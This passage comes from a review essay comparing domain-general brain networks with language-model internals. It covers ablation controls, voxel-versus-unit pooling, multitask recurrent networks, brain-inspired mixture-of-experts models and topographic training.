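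The problem seems milder for feed-forward neurons than for residual-stream values. Han and colleagues zeroed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in Qwen2.5-32B, and scores on tasks in other domains fell by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, which suggests that zeroing did not break the model. Within a domain, zeroing lowered scores by 8.5 points for language and 1.5 for social reasoning, similar to the drops of 6.2 and 1.9 points with mean ablation.

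The natural control is to compare several forms of ablation. Han's and Kryvosheieva's groups did this, but the two MD studies reported no such comparison.

### Every task arrives as text

A language model receives every problem as text, so damaging its ability to read lowers scores in every domain, just as losing a domain-general unit would.

Damage to a model's ability to read a prompt can even look like an effect of difficulty. Suppose that after an ablation, the model has a 95% chance of reading each fact in a prompt correctly, independently of the others. It will read every fact correctly in 90% of problems with two facts (0.95²), but in only 66% of problems with eight (0.95⁸). The ablation therefore does more harm on the harder problems, even though the model's ability to reason is unchanged.

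The best control keeps the text the same and varies only the reasoning required. For example, a model could read eight statements about who is taller than whom, then answer one question that repeats a statement and asks whether it appeared, and another that asks who is tallest. If an ablation harms only the second answer, it probably did not impair the model's reading of the statements. Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly used economic games in which two questions about the same story required different kinds of thinking, but they did not vary difficulty this way.

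Another control is to score neurons only at the last token, as Han and colleagues did. This leaves out much of the processing of earlier tokens, but it doesn't exclude every unit involved in reading, since at the last token the model also has to gather information from the earlier ones. They found language neurons, unlike reasoning neurons, in the early layers as well as the later ones, which suggests that models interpret the text before they reason about it.

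AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest testing models that accept pictures or sound as well as text, to see whether the same units respond whatever form a task takes. Jamaa and colleagues tested some models that accept pictures, but still used written sums to locate the units. A better test would be to use written problems to locate the units, then remove those units while the model does a spatial task shown as a picture. The easy and hard versions of the spatial task would have the same short instruction.

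### General regions made of specialised cells

The MD network itself might fail a unit-by-unit test, because its generality was found at the level of regions. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* (Tamber-Rosenau, Newton and Marois, 2024) examined whether that generality extends to smaller groups of cells.

The study compared pairs of tasks that differed in one of three ways:

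- **Mental process.** People saw coloured discs. In one task each of six colours had its own button. In the other, five colours meant pressing the same button and the sixth meant doing nothing.
- **Type of information.** People remembered either the positions or the shapes of two irregular figures.
- **Senses and responses.** People pressed a button for each of three faces, or spoke a set response to each of three sounds.

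Sixteen people did the first two experiments, and the third used existing scans of 12 others. For regions active in both tasks of a pair, the researchers trained a program to distinguish the tasks by their patterns of activity across voxels. They first subtracted the region's average activity so that the program could not rely on one task producing a stronger overall response, and they always tested the program on a scanning run not used in training.

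Tamber-Rosenau and colleagues found that activity in every MD region distinguished at least one pair of tasks. They then searched the whole cortex in small spheres of 33 voxels. Of the cortex that distinguished all three pairs, 55.2% lay inside the MD network, and most of the rest lay next to it. They conclude that MD regions are mosaics of specialised groups of cells, and that fully general cells are probably rare.

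The results show that the tasks engage some parts of these regions differently, but they cannot show how specialised those parts are. Suppose one voxel responds at 10.2 to task A and 10.0 to task B, while its neighbour does the reverse. The program could learn to tell the tasks apart even though 98% of the response is shared. Above-chance accuracy can therefore reflect a slight bias among cells that serve both tasks.

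The comparison of mental processes is also confounded by movement, because the discs were identical but only one task required a button press. The researchers corrected for head movement, but this does not remove brain activity involved in preparing a press.

Each voxel in the two new experiments was 3 mm across and would contain about 430,000 cells at the density Shapson-Coe and colleagues measured. Tamber-Rosenau and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out single cells that serve every task, or cells that respond to a combination of features. They also consider Duncan's proposal that general cells temporarily adapt to the current task. Their program relied on patterns that stayed stable across a whole session, and they count such stable differences as specialisation, but cells that adapt in the same way each time a task returns would also produce them. It is therefore still unknown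 whether the MD network is general at the level of cells.

### What should a fair comparison pool over?

At the same density, a single 2 mm voxel contains about 130,000 cells, nearly the same as the number of residual-stream units in all 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B. Cells and model units are not equivalent, but the comparison gives an idea of how much coarser a voxel is than a single unit. Nobody has shown that individual brain cells respond in every domain, so requiring this of one model unit sets a stricter standard than the brain is known to meet. A voxel is more comparable to a group of units, and the MD network to a set of such groups.

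Researchers cannot group a model's neurons by position, as a scanner does with brain cells, because neighbouring entries in a model's vectors have no special relation to each other. They could instead use existing components, such as an attention head or the feed-forward part of one layer, or group neurons whose activity rises and falls together over varied text, much as neuroscientists find brain networks from activity recorded while people rest. Yu and colleagues grouped neurons in a similar way, but did not compare easy and hard problems.

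Averaging the activations within a group would be a mistake because opposite changes cancel. If two values change by +2 and −2 on a hard problem, their average stays the same. The fMRI signal does not cancel like this, since it may not distinguish excitation from inhibition. A fairer measure would be the size of the group's output, such as the square root of the mean squared activation. A scan also adds up activity over several seconds, so researchers should report the total over a model's written reasoning. They should also report the average per token, so that longer answers are not mistaken for stronger activity.

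Pooling creates a problem of its own, because a large enough group will take part in everything, as whole feed-forward parts did in the circuits that Hanna and colleagues found. The brain studies avoid this problem because other regions, such as the temporal poles, fail the same test even though their voxels also pool huge numbers of cells. Groups of model units would need the same comparison. If some groups respond to difficulty in every domain while others of equal size and equal importance for predicting text do not, the model has something comparable to the MD network at the scale where neuroscientists have observed it. Researchers could then look inside those groups for shared neurons or directions, which is far easier in a model than in a brain.

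## What happens when shared or specialised parts are trained or built in?

Researchers can train a network small enough to examine completely, or build a model with separate parts and test what each one does. Either way, they know more about what a search for general parts should find than they would with a finished language model.

### Many tasks in one small network

The small networks in this research are recurrent, meaning that the same units update again and again as time passes. If *x*ₜ is the list of activities at step *t* and *u*ₜ is the input, then

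*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*Wx*ₜ + *Uu*ₜ)

Here *W* contains the connection weights between units, *U* contains the weights from the input, and *f* is a nonlinear function. Because each step starts from the activity of the previous one, the network can store information by maintaining the same pattern of activity after the input ends.

*Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes four typical tasks. The network receives a direction, such as 90°, and has to report either the same direction or the opposite one. In two of the tasks the direction stays available until the response, and in the other two it disappears before then. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes a larger set of 15 tasks, with an extra input that indicates which task applies.

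Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained single networks on 20 tasks that involved working memory, decisions, categories and the control of responses. The units formed clusters that specialised in different processes, although the design did not divide them. Han and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, as groups of neurons that each take part in only one task. The difference matters because a cluster that handles memory for every task that needs it is somewhat general, unlike one that serves a single task.

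### A pattern that no single unit contains

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, analysed the activity of whole networks. They found that the networks reused certain patterns, which they call dynamical motifs, in several tasks. For instance, different tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of activity states, with each point on the ring representing one direction.

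An invented network with four units shows how a ring can serve several tasks:

| Remembered direction | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output can recover the direction from two differences, unit 1 minus unit 3 and unit 2 minus unit 4. Reversing both signs gives the opposite direction. The ring therefore works for both tasks, but no single unit is enough to identify the direction. Unit 1, for example, has the same value for 90° and 270°.

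A standard localizer would miss this ring if every unit is at zero when the network has nothing to remember. Each unit's average over the four directions is also zero, so a contrast between remembering and not remembering would show no difference in any unit. To find the ring, researchers would have to measure how much each unit varies between directions, or examine all four units together.

Ablation could also miss it. With unit 1 set to zero, the network still outputs 0° correctly from a weaker signal, but it outputs about 63° when the correct answer is 45°. If the ring were spread across hundreds of units, removing one would barely change the output.

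In the networks that Driscoll and colleagues trained, whether a motif belonged to particular units depended partly on the network's design. When they allowed only positive activity, clusters of units carried out the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that depended on its motif. Residual-stream values in a transformer can be positive or negative, so by analogy they may be a poor place to look for reusable parts. The analogy is loose because Driscoll's networks are tiny and process a few changing signals instead of text.

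The tasks are also much more alike than arithmetic and spatial memory are. Many of them involve a direction and a simple response, so a shared way of storing directions is unsurprising. The networks show that training can produce reusable patterns, but not that it produces a pattern that responds to difficulty in unlike domains.

### Four experts modelled on brain networks

Language models can also have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several alternative components, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses which of them will process each token. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, used this idea to build a model with four experts per layer, each based on a brain network:

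- a language expert, based on the language network
- a logic expert, based on the MD network
- a social expert, based on the theory of mind network
- a world expert, for general knowledge, based on the default mode network

They started with an ordinary pretrained model and made four copies of every layer, including its attention heads and feed-forward part. At each layer, a router scores the four copies and sends the token to the one with the highest score. If the scores for the token "12" are 0.6 for logic, 0.2 for language, 0.15 for world and 0.05 for social, only the logic copy processes it. The next layer's router chooses again. The model therefore stores four copies of each layer but does about as much computation per token as the original. Each copy can still read all the earlier tokens, whichever copies processed them.

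The copies begin identical, so training has to make them different. It has three stages:

1. The researchers collected 3,055 problems with worked solutions, and the language model GPT-4o assigned each sentence of a solution to one of the experts. Only that expert learned from the sentence.
2. They froze the experts and trained the routers on the same examples, without the labels, to choose experts that predict the next token well.
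3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, again without labels.

The last stage contained about 300 times as many examples as the first, but the experts remained specialised. Routing probably helps to preserve this specialisation, because if a router sends almost all mathematics to the logic expert, the social expert gets little chance to learn any.

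After training, the routers sent arithmetic mostly to the logic expert and questions about people mostly to the social expert. Across 1,000 six-word sentences, the routers' preference for the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much each sentence concerned mental states. In the early layers, most tokens went to the language expert whatever the subject. The training did not require this pattern, which resembles Han and colleagues' finding of language neurons in the early layers of ordinary models.

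### What does the logic expert do?

Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert severely reduced performance on most benchmarks. Results were more mixed on BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, where some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several.

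The researchers knew where each expert was, so they could also check whether the brain localizers found the right one. They ran the arithmetic localizer that had given weak results in ordinary language models and selected the top 10% of units. In both models covered in the main results, these units were mostly in the logic expert. The theory of mind localizer picked out the social expert much less clearly, perhaps because it used only 10 pairs of stories.

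The success of the arithmetic localizer is encouraging because it shows that the method can find a part that specialises in mathematics when a model has one. It doesn't show whether the method could find a part that responds to difficulty in general. If the routers send both hard and easy sums to the logic expert, most of the units whose activity differs between the two will be in that expert, even if it does no extra work on hard problems.

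The logic expert's training also makes it an incomplete model of the MD network. Of the 1,027 problems the researchers chose for it, 627 were in mathematics, 200 in logic and 200 in physics. They put 100 spatial problems in the world expert's set, although memory for locations is a standard test of the MD network in people. GPT-4o labelled each sentence separately, so some steps of those problems may still have gone to the logic expert. But the labels divided the solutions by kind of thinking, not by difficulty, so even an easy sum belongs to the logic expert and even a hard question about what one person thinks another believes belongs to the social expert.

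A closer counterpart to the MD network would be an additional expert that handles the difficult steps in every domain. Researchers could label steps as difficult when they are the ones a smaller model most often gets wrong. They could then check whether the expert passes the four tests for such a counterpart.

Dividing the models into experts did not make them more accurate overall than ordinary ones. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers. The undivided models have no experts. The models with unlabelled experts have the same four copies per layer, but the researchers trained them on all the data together without assigning sentences to experts.

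| Starting model | Version | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Reasoning puzzles (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Undivided | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Unlabelled experts | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Brain-inspired experts | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Undivided | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
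| Llama-3.2-3B | Unlabelled experts | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Brain-inspired experts | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

Splitting a model into unlabelled experts lowered its scores, and assigning roles to the experts recovered much of the loss. The smaller model averaged 25.1 with brain-inspired experts and 25.4 undivided. The larger model averaged 39.4 with brain-inspired experts and 41.3 undivided, and the 3.2-point gap on exam questions is too large to be noise. After further training on people's preferences between answers, the brain-inspired version was slightly ahead for two models with a billion parameters. So a model can have specialised parts with little loss of accuracy, at least up to 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

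Even with labelled examples, whether the experts specialised depended on which components they shared. When AlKhamissi and colleagues copied only the feed-forward parts and let the experts share their attention heads, the more common design, the same training worked for Llama-3.2-1B but failed for Llama-3.2-3B and for another model with 1.7 billion parameters.

### Units arranged on a sheet

A model can also gain spatial organisation without anyone assigning functions to its parts. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* describes Topo-Omni, which processes video, sound and text and is built from an existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The researchers gave each unit a fixed position on a simulated sheet of cortex, then trained the model on 4,364 videos so that neighbouring units would behave alike.

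For units *i* and *j*, let *r*ᵢⱼ be the correlation between their activities, and let their closeness be *d*ᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + distance). Training tries to reduce

*L*_spatial = ½ × (1 − the correlation between *r* and *d* across pairs of units)

Suppose three pairs of units are 1, 3 and 9 steps apart, with closeness values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. If their activities correlate at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.16, similarity is exactly proportional to closeness and the penalty is zero. Swapping the correlations of the nearest and most distant pairs raises the penalty to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. A second training term keeps the model's descriptions of videos close to the original model's, because otherwise training could reduce the spatial penalty by damaging the model's abilities.

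After this training, the researchers looked for the same three cognitive networks as in the localizer studies. They measured selectivity with *d*′, which is the difference between the average responses to two conditions, divided by the spread of the responses.

| Network | Contrast | Units | Selectivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences minus nonwords | 622 | 1.39 |
| MD | Arithmetic minus questions about stories | 586 | 0.54 |
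| Theory of mind | False beliefs minus outdated photographs | 598 | 0.15 |

If the responses follow normal curves with equal spread, a *d*′ of 0.54 means that a randomly chosen arithmetic item produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen story question about 65% of the time. The figure for the language contrast is 84%. The MD units therefore have a moderate preference for arithmetic, and their responses to the two conditions overlap considerably.

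The *t*-value for the MD units is extremely high (34.9), but the test treats the 586 units as independent observations. Training pushed neighbouring units to behave alike, so they provide much less evidence than 586 independent units would.

The contrast changes content as well as difficulty, so it could also select units specialised for numbers. The researchers did not compare hard and easy sums, or test the same units on memory or logic. Han and colleagues also point out that the study did not test whether its sets of reasoning units overlap or whether they affect the model's answers.

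The study did test whether visual regions play a causal role. Pushing the top 10% of face-selective units away from their usual response to faces reduced face recognition almost to zero, while recognition of bodies, scenes and objects remained largely intact. Researchers could do the same with the multiple-demand units and then test the model on easy and hard problems in several domains.

Spatial training may mostly have rearranged abilities that the original model already had. A version trained without the spatial rule matched the response profiles of human visual regions about equally well, and the three versions scored almost the same on a test that combines pictures, sound and text (43.8% for Topo-Omni, 43.4% for the original). The sheet is still useful for comparisons with the brain because researchers can group its units by position into small patches, treat each patch like a voxel,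 and check whether a region that looks general contains general units or a mixture of specialised ones.

### Why would a model keep a part in reserve?

None of these designs encourages a model to use some parts only when a problem is hard. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) studied models whose experts differ in complexity and found that this difference alone did not produce consistent pathways for different tasks. Pathways formed when training added other pressures, including a penalty for using the more complex experts. Harder tasks then tended to use more complex pathways, a pattern the researchers compare to the behaviour of the MD network.

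A small calculation shows why a penalty for using a complex expert can have this effect. Suppose a simple expert solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a complex expert solves 97% and 90%. Without a penalty, the complex expert is always the better choice. A penalty equivalent to 10 percentage points outweighs its 2-point gain on easy problems but not its 30-point gain on hard ones, so the complex expert becomes active mainly when problems are hard.

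Ordinary language models have no such penalty on activity, yet Han and colleagues found that they use largely different neurons for different domains. The penalty therefore seems unnecessary for specialisation by content. It may matter more for developing parts that show little activity until a task becomes difficult, which would help explain why researchers have found it easier to identify specialised parts in language models than a counterpart to the MD network. The evidence for this comes from small models on simple tasks, such as responding when a signal appears, so it only suggests what might be true of large ones.

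### From a working design to ordinary training

The brain-inspired experts show that a transformer can keep reasoning about numbers and reasoning about people in separate components and still perform about as well as an undivided model on most questions. They don't show that ordinary training produces the same separation, because the researchers supplied both the components and the labels that gave them their roles. Those roles survived the long final stage of training, which suggests that further training without labels need not erase a division once it exists.

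Having separate components does not guarantee that they will specialise. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. Eight of these are active at a time, along with one expert that all tokens share. The researchers recorded which experts the model used for different families of tasks, then disabled experts to see what they contributed. They grouped the tasks in advance, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared in this causal test. An expert can evidently receive many tokens from one kind of task without being essential to it.

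The shared expert in Command A+ is domain-general in a trivial sense, since every token passes through it, but it is just as active for a comma as for the decisive step of a proof. Building in a part that serves every task is much easier than building one that contributes more as tasks of many kinds become more difficult.

In *Building artificial neural circuits for domain-general cognition*, Achterberg, Duncan and colleagues (2023) argued that a model needs suitable built-in tendencies to handle new kinds of problem, and asked which features of the brain might provide them. They emphasised communication spread across the whole system, recurrence, and short-term changes in connections that make local computation more efficient. On this view, generality depends on how the parts of a system work together, so copying the list of brain networks in a model would not be enough.

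Transformers already have partial versions of some of these features. Written reasoning gives a model a form of recurrence, and attention and routing change how information flows through it. These similarities do not show that a transformer gets the same benefits as a brain, and the argument is a design proposal, not an experimental result. To test it, researchers could train models of equal size on the same data, adding one feature at a time, and compare them on easy and hard versions of tasks absent from their training.
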